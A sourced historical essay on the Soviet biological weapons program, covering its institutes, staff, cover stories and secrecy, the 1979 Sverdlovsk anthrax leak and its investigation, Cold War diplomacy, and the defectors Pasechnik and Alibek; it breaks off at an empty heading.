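| Run by | Site | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | Kirov | Research on bacteria; lead institute from the 1950s |
| Ministry of Defence | Zagorsk | Research on viruses |
| Ministry of Defence | Sverdlovsk | Production, until an accident in 1979 |
| Ministry of Defence | Vozrozhdeniye Island, Aral Sea | Open-air testing |
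| Biopreparat | Obolensk | Research on bacteria |
| Biopreparat | Koltsovo, Siberia ("Vector") | Research on viruses |
| Biopreparat | Leningrad | Biochemical research, under Vladimir Pasechnik |
| Biopreparat | Lyubuchany | Immunology and vaccines |
| Biopreparat | Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan | Development and production |
| Ministry of Agriculture | Vladimir, Pokrov and Otar | Animal diseases |
| Ministry of Agriculture | Golitsino and Tashkent | Crop diseases |

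### How large it was

Published figures for the program's staff range from 25,000 to 70,000, largely because they count different things. The lowest comes from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The highest is Alibek's count, reported by the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker in "Bioweapons from Russia" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1999).

| Staff | Given by | What the figure counts |
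|---|---|---|
| 25,000 to 32,000 | FAS | People in a network of 20 to 30 military and civilian laboratories |
| About 30,000 | Smithson | Biopreparat staff who belonged to the weapons program |
| About 40,000 | Issues in Science and Technology | Everyone Biopreparat employed, including 9,000 scientists and engineers |
| About 65,000 | Smithson | The whole program, across all ministries |
| About 70,000 | Issues in Science and Technology | The whole program, across all ministries |

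The estimates of 30,000 and 40,000 for Biopreparat probably differ because the larger one includes people who made ordinary drugs and vaccines. Both writers add about 15,000 for the Ministry of Defence and 10,000 for Agriculture. With Smithson's 30,000 for Biopreparat, that makes 55,000, so her total of 65,000 leaves 10,000 for Health, the Academy and everyone else. This seems too many, since Tucker put the Academy's share in the hundreds. Her total may include all 40,000 Biopreparat employees, in which case the three big employers account for all of it.

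"Over 50,000" is therefore a fair figure for everyone who worked in the weapons program, most of whom were not scientists, but it is not well confirmed. Alibek is a main source for both Smithson and Tucker, so their rough agreement does little to corroborate him.

The counts of sites are just as inconsistent. Leitenberg told Congress that the four main branches had 40 to 50 facilities between them, plus the island. His slides list five major institutes and 40 other facilities for Biopreparat alone. Smithson also puts the total at 40 to 50, but her figures for the separate branches add up to more than 70. Tucker counted 47 facilities outside the military and five within it. Presumably the lower totals leave out places that did some work for the program alongside their normal business, such as the anti-plague institutes.

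Much less is known about the program's funding. Smithson reports that in the winter of 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, then the Soviet leader, approved a five-year, billion-dollar plan for new agents and two new production plants. That can't be the whole budget, since it excludes the cost of running existing facilities. Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, thought biological weapons cost a small fraction of what other arms did. The colonel at Fort Detrick had made the same argument to Meselson.

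### A civilian industry that was partly real

The open decree of 1974 on civilian biotechnology provided cover for the secret edict of 1971. A director who hired molecular biologists or ordered fermentation equipment could then cite a published government policy.

The 1974 decree was good cover because its civilian aims were real, and it need not have been written as a disguise. Zilinskas treats the decree as more or less unavoidable, because once the military had decided to acquire modern biotechnology, civilian institutes that could also use it were bound to find out. Ovchinnikov had also wanted to revive civilian biology all along.

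Many of Biopreparat's plants also made veterinary and pharmaceutical goods, which they sold at home and abroad. Estimates of its civilian work differ in what they count. Leitenberg says civilian work made up 15 per cent of what the institutes did and served as cover. According to FAS, the staff was split roughly evenly between new weapons and "cures and antidotes". The second category is broader than civilian work, since an antidote may be a medicine for the public or protection for the troops who would use the weapon.

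The anti-plague institutes offered a different kind of cover, because their scientists published some of their research. Zilinskas notes that some of these papers could easily be classed as defence against biological weapons, but that Soviet journals never labelled them that way. A foreign reader would have seen ordinary work on infectious disease.

Officials also took more conventional precautions. The institutes had post office box numbers for addresses. Biopreparat was P.O. Box A-1063, and the 15th Directorate was A-1968. Central Committee papers referred to biological weapons as "special problems". The Ministry of Trade covertly bought equipment and laboratory animals for the program. Smithson describes scientists living in remote, closed towns that did not appear on maps. Some did, but Pasechnik's institute was in Leningrad, the country's second-largest city. It didn't need a remote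 site because it appeared to be making medicines.

When it ratified the Convention in 1975, the Soviet government stated that it did not possess any biological weapons.

### What the staff were told

Soviet officials called a cover story a "legend", and a Biopreparat institute had two. The open legend, for local people and anyone without access, was that the institute did civilian research. Employees with more access learned the closed legend, that the institute was secretly working on defence against germ attack, a subject known as the Fifth Problem. Only those with a special "F clearance" officially knew that the work was offensive. This clearance was stricter than the nuclear one, and Zilinskas compares it to the American system for restricting the most sensitive intelligence.

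The closed legend was the better cover story because a secret defensive project would explain the guards, the secrecy papers and the KGB officers in the building, which civilian research could not. Defensive work was also lawful, since the Convention permits work on protection. An employee who guessed that the institute had a military purpose could therefore be told that he was right without learning that it was breaking a treaty.

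Smithson describes four levels of access, a slight difference from Leitenberg's three. In her account, scientists who learned that the work was offensive got only an overview at first, and a smaller group then received details of particular weapons. People signed a new secrecy pledge at each level. Few knew the full scope of the work, even in their own institute.

At Vector, only 30 of the 4,200 employees had F clearance, the top level. If other institutes were similar, nearly all of the 50,000 or more people in the program were officially working on something else.

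The cover stories probably did less to deceive the staff than to give them something they could say and a reason not to ask questions. Igor Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, said that only someone with his mother's milk still wet on his lips could have failed to understand what the work was for. Newcomers noticed the unusual security at nearby buildings and found it odd that they could not discuss their research with the laboratory next door. They grew suspicious but kept quiet. One scientist vomited within minutes of having those suspicions confirmed.

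Scientists at the military institutes heard about the Convention, along with the claim that the Americans were breaking it. Biopreparat's scientists say nobody told them about the Convention. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but their claim could be true. When *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the treaty had come into force, it left out Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy stocks.

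Two KGB departments in every institute kept the records and controlled all communications. Only a handful of trusted scientists could travel abroad. The Ministry of Justice had special courts, judges and lawyers for any legal trouble involving the program's sites or staff, so that disputes would stay inside the system. The program also rewarded its staff with good pay, holidays and access to shops closed to ordinary citizens. Smithson found that many scientists objected to the work in private but thought leaving would have extreme consequences. They had no free newspaper or independent member of parliament to go to, and no senior scientist escaped until 1989.

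Most of the government did not know about the program either. According to Leitenberg, only four people "knew everything" in 1990: Gorbachev, the defence minister, the head of the KGB and the party secretary for the defence industry. He adds that people at the Military-Industrial Commission presumably did too. Diplomats who denied that the program existed might well have believed their own denials.

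### Plants that waited for orders

The Soviet Union stockpiled germ weapons, but it put much of its effort into mobilisation capacity, meaning plants kept ready to switch to making weapons when ordered. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight such plants. Together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order given in expectation of a major war with the United States. Tucker named standby plants at Omutninsk, Pokrov, Berdsk, Penza, Kurgan and Stepnogorsk, and Leitenberg's slides add Vladimir.

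Keeping plants ready to make weapons when ordered was much easier to hide than a stockpile. Fermenters also make medicines, dairy products and alcohol, and, as Smithson points out, a weapons plant is hard to tell from a civilian one even from the inside. In peacetime an inspector might have found a plant making civilian goods, or idle machinery that somebody could say was meant for them. The most incriminating things were the plan for when the order came and the reason for having so much capacity, and both were on paper or in people's heads.

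The Convention was poorly suited to dealing with standby plants, because it judges agents by their type and quantity, and an idle plant may contain none. Leitenberg thinks the plants "certainly imply intentions of use". That is a reasonable inference for someone who knows what they were for, but a visitor would have found it hard to establish such intentions from a tour of the building.

The Soviet Union also kept stocks of agent, machines for filling bomblets and a large test site, none of which it could easily pass off as civilian. Officials removed the filling machines and destroyed the stocks between 1989 and 1991, when foreign inspections had become a real possibility. According to Alibek, some plants produced agents continuously and kept filled weapons on standby. The CIA and the Pentagon concluded that he exaggerated how much the country made, or could have made, in a year. But Americans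 who later visited Stepnogorsk found what Smithson calls "astonishing production capacities", so he may have been right about the general scale even if he overstated the quantities.

### What the program achieved

By 1990 the Soviet military had proof-tested 13 agents and the systems to deliver them, according to Leitenberg. Other counts are close. Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the defence industry, told Gorbachev in a May 1990 memorandum that the Ministry of Defence had 12 "recipes" by 1985, and the means to use them. Tucker, citing defectors, wrote that military scientists had studied about 50 agents and made weapons from about a dozen. Zilinskas lists 15 agents for the years after 1972, but four of those are livestock diseases.

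Ovchinnikov had won support for the program by pointing to the new genetics, yet Leitenberg found that every agent in the stockpile was from the older generation, with no genetic modification. Newer agents had passed their tests by 1990, but then the Soviet Union began to collapse. Smithson, drawing on accounts from former scientists, writes that some altered strains did go into weapons. The two claims may be compatible, because Leitenberg rules out only genetically engineered strains, and microbiologists could alter microbes by selection long before they could engineer them. Either way, nearly two decades of expansion had added little to the stockpile that depended on the new genetics.

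The research itself was more impressive. Western scientists who later visited Biopreparat's laboratories were appalled by its purpose, but they admired what its scientists had achieved with mediocre equipment.

Delivery was the program's weakest part. The military had bombs and spray tanks for about 20 medium-range aircraft, and Soviet designers seem to have copied their bomblet almost directly from designs that the Pentagon had carelessly published. Alibek claims that in 1988 officials decided to put biological agents on the SS-18, a missile that could reach the United States with several warheads. Leitenberg rejects this, saying that Alibek did not mention it when American officials debriefed him and that US intelligence does not believe the weapon existed. Work on a biological warhead for the SS-18 had begun in the 1970s, but it stalled and nobody finished it.

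Leitenberg's argument is more convincing. The debriefers would have wanted to hear about a missile aimed at American cities before anything else, and it is hard to see why Alibek would have left it out and then put it in a book. But the stalled project means that somebody in Moscow wanted such a weapon.

### What secrecy cost

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, has interviewed former weapons scientists from both superpowers about why the work was so hard. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), she argued that expertise and information are not enough for a program to succeed, because much depends on less tangible things such as how it organises and manages its people. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. They pass it on by working side by side, which a compartmented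 program discourages.

Her best example is Vector, an institute that began in the 1970s with first-rate virologists who had never worked on weapons. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says they took about five years to learn how, even though experienced weapons scientists from another Soviet site came to train them. She thinks it would have taken much longer without the trainers. Veterans of the American program, which had started from nothing, told her it needed about two decades to reach the same point. But the example also shows that the Soviet program did let knowledge pass between institutes in this case, and benefited from it.

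More often, the separate parts of the program did not share their work. Domaradskij's memoir, as retold in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a scientist named Anisimov who moved from the military institute at Sverdlovsk to a Biopreparat laboratory in 1984. He wanted a doctorate for work he had done in his old job, so he stole a sample of the microbe he had developed there and took it with him. He denied the theft, but a test showed where the sample had come from, and senior officials reportedly covered the matter up.

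This is only one man's anecdote, and Anisimov's motive was personal. Still, both institutes belonged to the same program and were funded by the same directorate, yet one institute's result reached the other through a theft. The episode also suggests that the secrecy had limits, because it happened when security was at its tightest.

The state also duplicated work at a higher level. Leitenberg reports that the Ministry of Defence was "not enthused" by the decision to build a program around genetics and partly kept to its old methods. The state was then paying for two approaches to the same weapons, in separate institutes whose scientists mostly could not share their findings.

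Secrecy also made bad work harder to catch. In open science, other laboratories try to repeat a surprising finding, but in the Soviet programme there might have been nobody with both the skill and the clearance to try. *ISSF Roundtable 9-3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), summarising Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on the subject, lists secrecy, rigid central planning, shortages and political interference as reasons why Soviet weapons scientists concentrated on following "correct" procedures and sometimes faked their results.

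Secrecy's share of the delay is hard to estimate. Soviet factories with nothing to hide also falsified their production records, and Lysenko had left even civilian biology in poor shape, so a completely open Soviet program would still have been slow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews give good reason to think that secrecy made it slower, but they don't show by how much.

The worst effect of the secrecy may have been the lack of outside review. Leitenberg, like Meselson, suggests that the program may have "run amok". An ordinary weapon would have had to compete for money, and rival services and planners would have asked how it would reach its target. Most of them weren't cleared to know that these weapons existed. Leitenberg still doesn't know whom the Ministry of Defence meant to use them against, or whether the Central Committee ever discussed the question.

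## What foreign governments knew before 1989

American intelligence officers were looking for Soviet germ weapons by 1951, and six years later they had photographs of the test range without being able to say what it was. Lexow and Hoptman, in *The Enigma of Soviet BW*, told the story to their CIA colleagues in a secret article written some time after 1959. (BW stands for biological warfare.)

The first lead came from a former German intelligence officer named Hirsch, who identified Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea as a test site. Analysts read whatever they could find about the region's fishing, climate and geology, but learned almost nothing about the island. In 1957, high-altitude photographs showed more than 150 buildings there. Some looked like barracks for about 1,400 people. Others stood inside a high wall and could have been laboratories. Tracks led south to five sites that each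 had a tower.

The analysts had suspected the island for years, so at first they took this for a germ warfare range. But the apparent grids for measuring how a test cloud spreads were small and ill-defined, there was no sophisticated landing strip, and people seemed to live on a smaller island directly downwind. The analysts could be certain only that the site was military. Lexow and Hoptman concluded that there was "no firm evidence" of an offensive program, and that evidence of a highly developed one should have appeared by then, as it had for the Soviet nuclear and chemical programs.

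The island was in fact the program's open-air test range. The two men were less wrong about the program as a whole, since Domaradskij also thought it unproductive in the 1960s. But they inferred from the lack of evidence that there was little to find, and that inference became unreliable once the Soviet leadership decided to expand and hide the program.

Better cameras could not have reliably distinguished a weapons plant from a vaccine plant, because both may have the same fences, guard posts and layout, especially if an army runs the vaccine plant. Émigrés could report what doctors and neighbours were saying, but few had worked inside a weapons institute.

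### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. The army had a microbiology institute there, in a military settlement called Compound 19. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, somebody removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines ran as usual for several hours. Spores drifted over the south of the city.

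*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) is the source for most of the details of what followed. The first person the researchers could trace fell ill on 4 April. Doctors confirmed anthrax a week later, and ambulances then took most suspected cases to a single hospital, whose records the KGB later confiscated. Medical teams visited patients' homes, handed out antibiotics and disinfected kitchens. Clinics vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Posters warned against uninspected meat, and officials at checkpoints on the roads from the south confiscated and burned it. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees. Washing trees makes little sense against contaminated meat, but an honest health service might have taken most of the other measures whether or not meat was the source.

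The news got out six months later, in October 1979, when a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt briefly reported that a germ accident had killed thousands. Early in 1980 it added that an explosion at a military site near Sverdlovsk had released anthrax. American analysts then went back to their satellite images and intercepts from spring 1979. According to Wampler and Blanton, they found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov. The analysts apparently saw the importance of this evidence only after émigrés had told them where and when to look.

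More reports, some of them conflicting, arrived over the next few years. Two dentists said doctor friends had told them of an accident with a biochemical weapon. Other informants had heard of a gas explosion or an accident at a chemical factory.

### Accusation and denial in March 1980

The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* set out the American case in March 1980. The committee thought the disease was probably pulmonary anthrax, which people catch by inhaling spores. It noted that Soviet officials usually announced natural epidemics but had kept quiet about this one. It argued that so many deaths implied more of the agent than any peaceful purpose would need, and found a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons program. The State Department agreed that the accident pointed to weapons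 stocks but saw too little evidence that the site was producing any at the time. The argument based on the number of deaths was the weakest, because nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how many people had died or how large a dose had killed them.

The parties to the Convention were then in Geneva for their first Review Conference, from 3 to 21 March. The American ambassador in Moscow raised Sverdlovsk on 17 March, and the press had the story within a day. A State Department spokesman spoke of "disturbing indications" of a violation, according to Time's *Infected meat or a weapon*.

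The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied on 20 March, the day before the conference closed. The State Department's *Soviet Reply to Démarche on Sverdlovsk BW Incident* (1980) gives the American embassy's translation. The ministry said that anthrax had broken out naturally among animals, and that people had caught the intestinal form by eating meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. It said that nobody had imposed a quarantine. It concluded that the outbreak had nothing to do with the Convention, and accused the Americans of trying to "cast a shadow" on the treaty in the middle of its review.

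This was a well-chosen cover story. Anthrax was endemic in the region, livestock had died of it that spring, and newspapers had warned people about meat. The story also put the outbreak outside the treaty, so Moscow could refuse further questions without seeming to neglect its duty to consult.

US officials had not decided what to do if the Soviet Union denied everything. Earle, the director of the US arms control agency, reported in *Congressional Consultations on BW Convention Compliance Question* that Senator Frank Church had asked him what they would do in that case. Earle could only reply that officials were waiting for the Soviet answer and giving "general consideration" to further steps. A congressman suggested extending the conference until an answer came, but it closed on schedule with the question unresolved.

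### The scientists who doubted the accusation

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson to examine its evidence, and he was not persuaded. Because the deaths had continued for nearly two months, American analysts believed that the first victims inhaled spores and later ones ate infected cattle. Meselson pointed out that none of the evidence described intestinal anthrax. This made him doubt the sources, who were mostly passing on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor who spoke fluent Russian had also been living in Sverdlovsk that April and noticed nothing unusual. Other scientists objected that spores from Compound 19 might have come from lawful defensive research.

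These were fair objections, and Meselson had found a flaw in the American theory. But the lack of intestinal cases was an even bigger problem for the Soviet account, which depended on them.

Soviet doctors later supplied the missing cases. In 1986 Moscow invited Meselson to meet four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak. He told American officials afterwards that the Soviets had not given a satisfactory explanation but that their story "seemed to hang together". The officials complained that he had not asked "tough questions". In April 1988 two of the physicians spoke at scientific meetings in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and said 64 of the intestinal patients had died. Meselson called the account "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. In 1994 he and his colleagues recalled their view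 more cautiously, saying the Soviets had made a plausible case but needed more evidence.

The CIA did not believe the physicians. In a May 1988 report subtitled "The Deception Continues", its analysts criticised, among other things, the Soviet explanation of why so many victims were men, which was that the head of the household got the largest portion of meat and that drinking had made men's stomachs more vulnerable. The analysts were right to call this a fabrication. But outsiders had to choose between doctors who presented autopsy data in public and an intelligence agency that kept its sources secret, so it's not surprising that some scientists believed the doctors.

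### Where the victims were on 2 April

The argument could not be settled while Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners. Meselson's team visited in June 1992 and again in August 1993. One member, Olga Yampolskaya, had treated victims in intensive care and was one of the four physicians Meselson had met in Moscow.

The team had to reconstruct the missing hospital records. The Russian government had used KGB files to list 68 people who had died, so it could compensate their families. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of them and with nine survivors or their families. The team also copied names from gravestones and obtained pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They removed three people from the list because their preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths. They also documented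 11 survivors.

The researchers then worked out where each patient had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. They knew the home and workplace of 66 of the 77 patients. They assumed that most workers were at their workplaces, and that pensioners, night workers and people on holiday were at home. This placed 57 of the 66 in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked outside the strip but lived in it.

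Five men who lived and worked elsewhere helped to fix the date. They had attended army reserve classes at Compound 32, next door to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening. If they caught anthrax there, it was in the daytime and no earlier than that Monday. The first known patient fell ill on the Wednesday. Airport weather records showed that between those two dates the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday, from about four in the morning until seven in the evening. Winds from that direction made up less than 2 per cent of the readings for the rest of April.

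The team also found that six villages where livestock had died of anthrax lay in line with the strip, up to 50 kilometres from Compound 19.

Bad meat could not plausibly have produced this pattern. Families across the city would have eaten it, and there is no reason its victims would have spent their days in a strip that matched one day's wind. The timing of the animal deaths also does not fit the Soviet account, in which an outbreak among livestock started in late March and spread to people. The earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis came on 5 April, a day after the first person fell ill. Other papers mention a sheep slaughtered on 28 March and another that died on 3 April, but the team found no diagnosis for either. The livestock evidently breathed in the same cloud as the people.

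The study also corrected the American theory, which attributed the late deaths to infected meat. The last fatal case began about six weeks after the release, but experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks, so a single day's exposure was enough to explain even the late deaths. It remained unclear why none of the patients was younger than 24. Meselson called the study "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*.

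The investigation proved where the spores came from but not why the army had them. The amount released mattered because a few grams might have come from vaccine research, but several kilograms could hardly have. The team had to estimate the amount from the share of people at a downwind ceramics factory who died, and two ways of interpreting the animal experiments gave estimates that differed by a factor of 150. Even the higher one was far below the American estimates.

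| Estimate by | Deaths | Spores released |
|---|---|---|
| CIA report on an émigré's account, October 1979 | 40 to 60 | Not given |
| US Air Force summary, 1980 | 200 to 2,000 | Not given |
| US military memorandum, 1981 | "Large number" | Tens of kilograms |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1986 | Not given here | Up to 10 kilograms |
| Soviet physicians, 1988 | 64 | None |
| Meselson and colleagues, 1994 | 66 | A few milligrams to nearly a gram |

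William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons program, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" when Meselson presented his estimate. Alibek sided with them and said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. The map of victims fit either view, so evidence of the work's purpose had to come mainly from people who had taken part in it.

In *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) reconstructed the anthrax bacterium's genome from the preserved tissue of two victims. They found no signs of drug resistance or genetic engineering. The strain resembled ordinary Russian ones, and its closest known relatives were two strains that laboratories use as vaccines. An earlier study, *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, found the sample consistent with claims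 that the weapon strain came from a rodent caught in Kirov in the 1950s.

An ordinary strain fits Leitenberg's finding that the Soviet stockpile contained no engineered agents. But it could have come from a sick cow or a weapons plant, so it doesn't help to choose between the meat story and the leak. In 1998 General Yevstigneyev, one of the directors of the military work, argued that a single release could not explain the four different strains that foreign experts had found in the victims. Sahl and colleagues saw no mixture of strains in their two specimens, though this doesn't rule out a mixture in other victims. Yevstigneyev also said that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the government's list of the dead includes five people who lived in Compound 19.

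### Yellow rain and other business with Moscow

In the 1980s the American government had none of this evidence, and it wanted other things from the Soviet Union. *Message From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter* describes a meeting on 4 October 1980 between Muskie and Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador who had once pressed Kissinger about the signing ceremony. Muskie raised Sverdlovsk along with Poland, a Soviet nuclear test, human rights and the construction of the new American embassy. He proposed talks between experts and mentioned "possible multilateral action" under the Convention. Dobrynin replied that the two governments had discussed Sverdlovsk "hundreds of times" and saw no use in continuing. Muskie said Washington still wanted to ratify SALT II, the treaty limiting nuclear missiles and bombers, and warned that the unanswered questions about Sverdlovsk could hurt its chances.

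Separate talks on chemical weapons were also in trouble. According to the State Department's history of the period, the Americans insisted on on-site inspection and the Soviets balked at it. The United States could have complained about Sverdlovsk to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, but never did.

Ronald Reagan's administration, which took office in January 1981, was willing to accuse Moscow in public, but it tied Sverdlovsk to a much weaker charge. American officials said that Soviet allies in Southeast Asia were attacking people with a poison called "yellow rain". In a February 1982 estimate, the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union had developed toxins and supplied them to Lao and Vietnamese forces, and that thousands of people had died in attacks since 1976. Meselson helped investigate, and he and other scientists argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings.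 The accusation eventually proved unsubstantiated.

Wampler and Blanton think this probably made Meselson more doubtful about Sverdlovsk, since the same agencies were making both charges. The US government encouraged people to judge the two together. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a public booklet from 1986, accuses the Soviet Union in a single sentence of keeping an offensive program and of supplying toxins in Southeast Asia. The first accusation was true, and if anything the agency understated it.

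American analysts were also less sure in private than the public charges suggested. In a 1980s assessment, the CIA wrote that it had documented testing in the Soviet Union but that its data did not "incontrovertibly" connect the tests to the agents it believed the program was making. Policymakers could reasonably act on a strong probability, but it was not enough to convince a sceptical scientist or a neutral government.

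### What the second review conference produced

For six years Soviet officials mostly refused to discuss the outbreak. They said more at the second Review Conference in September 1986, where one of them referred to a report on Sverdlovsk. The American embassy asked for a copy and received two and a half pages, according to a State Department cable (1988). The department was also annoyed that Moscow was discussing the subject mainly with private groups, and wanted it to answer the US government through official channels.

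The 1986 conference also agreed that governments would voluntarily exchange yearly reports on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Each side could ask about the other's reports but had no right to check the answers. The State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989) shows how slowly such questioning went. In July 1988 Washington asked where the army's Sverdlovsk institute was. Moscow replied in August and corrected its reply in December. In May 1989, ten years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, the Americans were still asking for clarification about the site.

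Soviet officials also wanted a fuller list of the laboratories that did biological defence research under contract to the Pentagon, which recalls the old suspicion that the American program had moved into universities and companies. The Americans offered to trade information step by step, starting with lists of published scientific papers, but these were unlikely to expose a program whose scientists already published innocent-looking papers.

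### The academicians' meeting of October 1989

Scientists from the two countries had been meeting separately from the diplomats. On 6 October 1989, a group led by Joshua Lederberg met Soviet colleagues in Moscow at the Shemyakin Institute, which Ovchinnikov had run until his death the year before. Lederberg's group included Alexis Shelokov, who later worked on the Sverdlovsk study. The National Academy of Sciences' *Meeting of Working Groups* (1989) records what they discussed.

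Sergei Prozorovskiy, on the Soviet side, made the boldest proposal, which was that each country's parliament set up a committee to monitor its own country's compliance and inspect the other country. Independent scientists would sit on each committee, members would hold permanent visas, and the press would cover the committee's work. The Americans were enthusiastic, and Lederberg said the changes under way in the Soviet Union made such ideas more credible.

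Later the group discussed an American plan to limit how much of each microbe a laboratory could hold. A Soviet colonel named Rayevskiy objected that the plan was too lax because, by his estimate, it would permit 500 tons of anthrax. Soviet standby plants could have made far more than that, but the American record doesn't show whether he or the other Soviet delegates knew this.

The next day the Americans visited the army's Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad, the first foreigners to do so. The chief of the General Staff had approved the visit at the last minute. The director, General Vladimirov, told them that his staff did no classified work and made nothing in large quantities. The visitors saw modest laboratories and a 1.5-litre tissue culture system. When Lederberg asked whether the institute worked on defence against germ attack, Vladimirov said that it studied natural diseases,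 and that measures against them would also protect troops if an enemy used the same microbes as weapons.

The visit lasted four hours instead of the planned two, and the atmosphere grew relaxed. Vladimirov may have told the Americans the truth about what they saw in Leningrad. But the Shemyakin Institute, which they had toured the day before and whose Western equipment they had admired, had done research for the weapons program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain late that month, by Leitenberg's dating.

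## What the defectors revealed

Pasechnik was the first senior scientist to leave the program for the West. The British government kept him out of public view, and no British newspaper had printed his name before the journalist Mark Urban published the first interview with him in January 1993.

According to *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993), officials offered Pasechnik his own institute in Leningrad, his native city, in 1975, when he was 38. Nobody told him directly why the state wanted it. He learned the program's aims from top-secret documents he received as director. The institute began work in earnest only in 1980, after years of fighting for staff, equipment and buildings.

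He knew his own laboratories at first hand, and he knew what Biopreparat's council ordered and some of what it discussed, including the idea of giving biological agents to special forces for undeclared wars. Because his institute was in the middle of a city, it worked with harmless vaccine strains and left the dangerous microbes to Obolensk and Koltsovo, so he had to know something about those places too. He told Urban that he left out of "disgust" with the work and a wish to help stop it. Urban writes that he defected on a business trip to Britain, while other accounts say he travelled to France and contacted the British embassy in Paris.

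Most accounts date Pasechnik's defection to October 1989. Zilinskas gives March 1989 in one passage of his 2016 paper, but this is almost certainly a slip. He mentions the date in passing, while explaining why interviews with Soviet planners never touched on biology, and Leitenberg, his co-author on the history of the program, gives October. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, gives late October. Christopher Davis, who helped debrief Pasechnik for Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, recalls an autumn arrival in the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*. The later date also fits the timing of the British and American protest to Moscow in May 1990, since the debriefing took several months. If Pasechnik had arrived in March, the two governments would have waited more than a year to protest.

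### What Pasechnik's debriefing changed

*Vladimir Pasechnik*, an obituary (Wright, 2001), credits Pasechnik with first alerting Western intelligence to the extent of the Soviet work. Davis's account suggests that he revealed the program's extent but not its existence. Davis says his colleagues were already "firmly of the opinion" by the mid-to-late 1980s that the Soviet Union had a large secret program. They had "quite a lot of the bones" and a little of the flesh, but not the detail about weapons.

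Analysts had also argued over whether any such program would be tactical, for use on a battlefield, or strategic, able to decide a whole war. Davis recalls that his heart sank when he read the first message about Pasechnik's information, because it pointed to a strategic program.

He was probably right about the choice of agents. Pasechnik's institute had orders to work intensively on plague from 1985. Pasechnik doubted that plague was much use in battle, since the fighting could be over before anyone fell ill, but in a city it could kill on a huge scale. But he directed a laboratory in Leningrad, and other organisations handled the aircraft and missiles, so he was in no position to tell his debriefers whether the weapons could reach the United States. Leitenberg later concluded that Soviet forces had no means of delivering germs to most of the country.

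A remark by Pasechnik also led American officials to rediscover their own government's old deception, in which a double agent sent false messages about a continuing American program. The CIA then studied what Soviet leaders had believed after 1969, according to Leitenberg's slides for CISSM.

### Alibek's view from headquarters

Alibek held a much higher post. He was first deputy chief of Biopreparat from 1988 to 1992 and had earlier run one of the program's largest production plants. According to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he had a driver, two armed bodyguards for secret business, and the income of a government minister. He also carried two versions of his identity card, one identifying him as an army officer and the other as a civilian employee.

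Alibek says he left because he stopped believing that the Americans had a biological weapons program, which was the reason he had been given for the work. In another television interview, Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he says he "strongly believed" in the American program until he toured its former sites with a Soviet delegation in 1991. He found the sites abandoned, and he knew that Soviet intelligence had no information about any others. He says General Yevstigneyev had told the officers from the 15th Directorate that he would fire them if they found no evidence of an American program. Alibek reported that there was none. He resigned from the army in January 1992, gave up his other posts in February, and defected to the United States that autumn.

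This account of his motives is flattering, but Davis, who was on the other side, supported part of it. He also thought that the tour had convinced some of the Soviet visitors, and that the hawks among them had then prevailed in Moscow.

The CIA spent a year debriefing Alibek, according to The Independent. NOVA's *Interviews with Biowarriors* recounts that the government also brought in William Patrick, the American weapons veteran who had scoffed at Meselson's estimate for Sverdlovsk. Patrick had spent years doing similar work, so Alibek could not easily have bluffed him.

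Pasechnik had run one institute, but Alibek could describe all of Biopreparat, including the plants on standby. He could also explain decisions that looked innocent from outside. After smallpox was eradicated, the World Health Organization let two laboratories keep the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Alibek says he visited the minister of health several times in the early 1990s to ask that the Moscow collection be moved to Vector, the institute at Koltsovo. Vector was already working on smallpox in secret, and he wanted the official collection there as cover.

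### Popov and a fourth source

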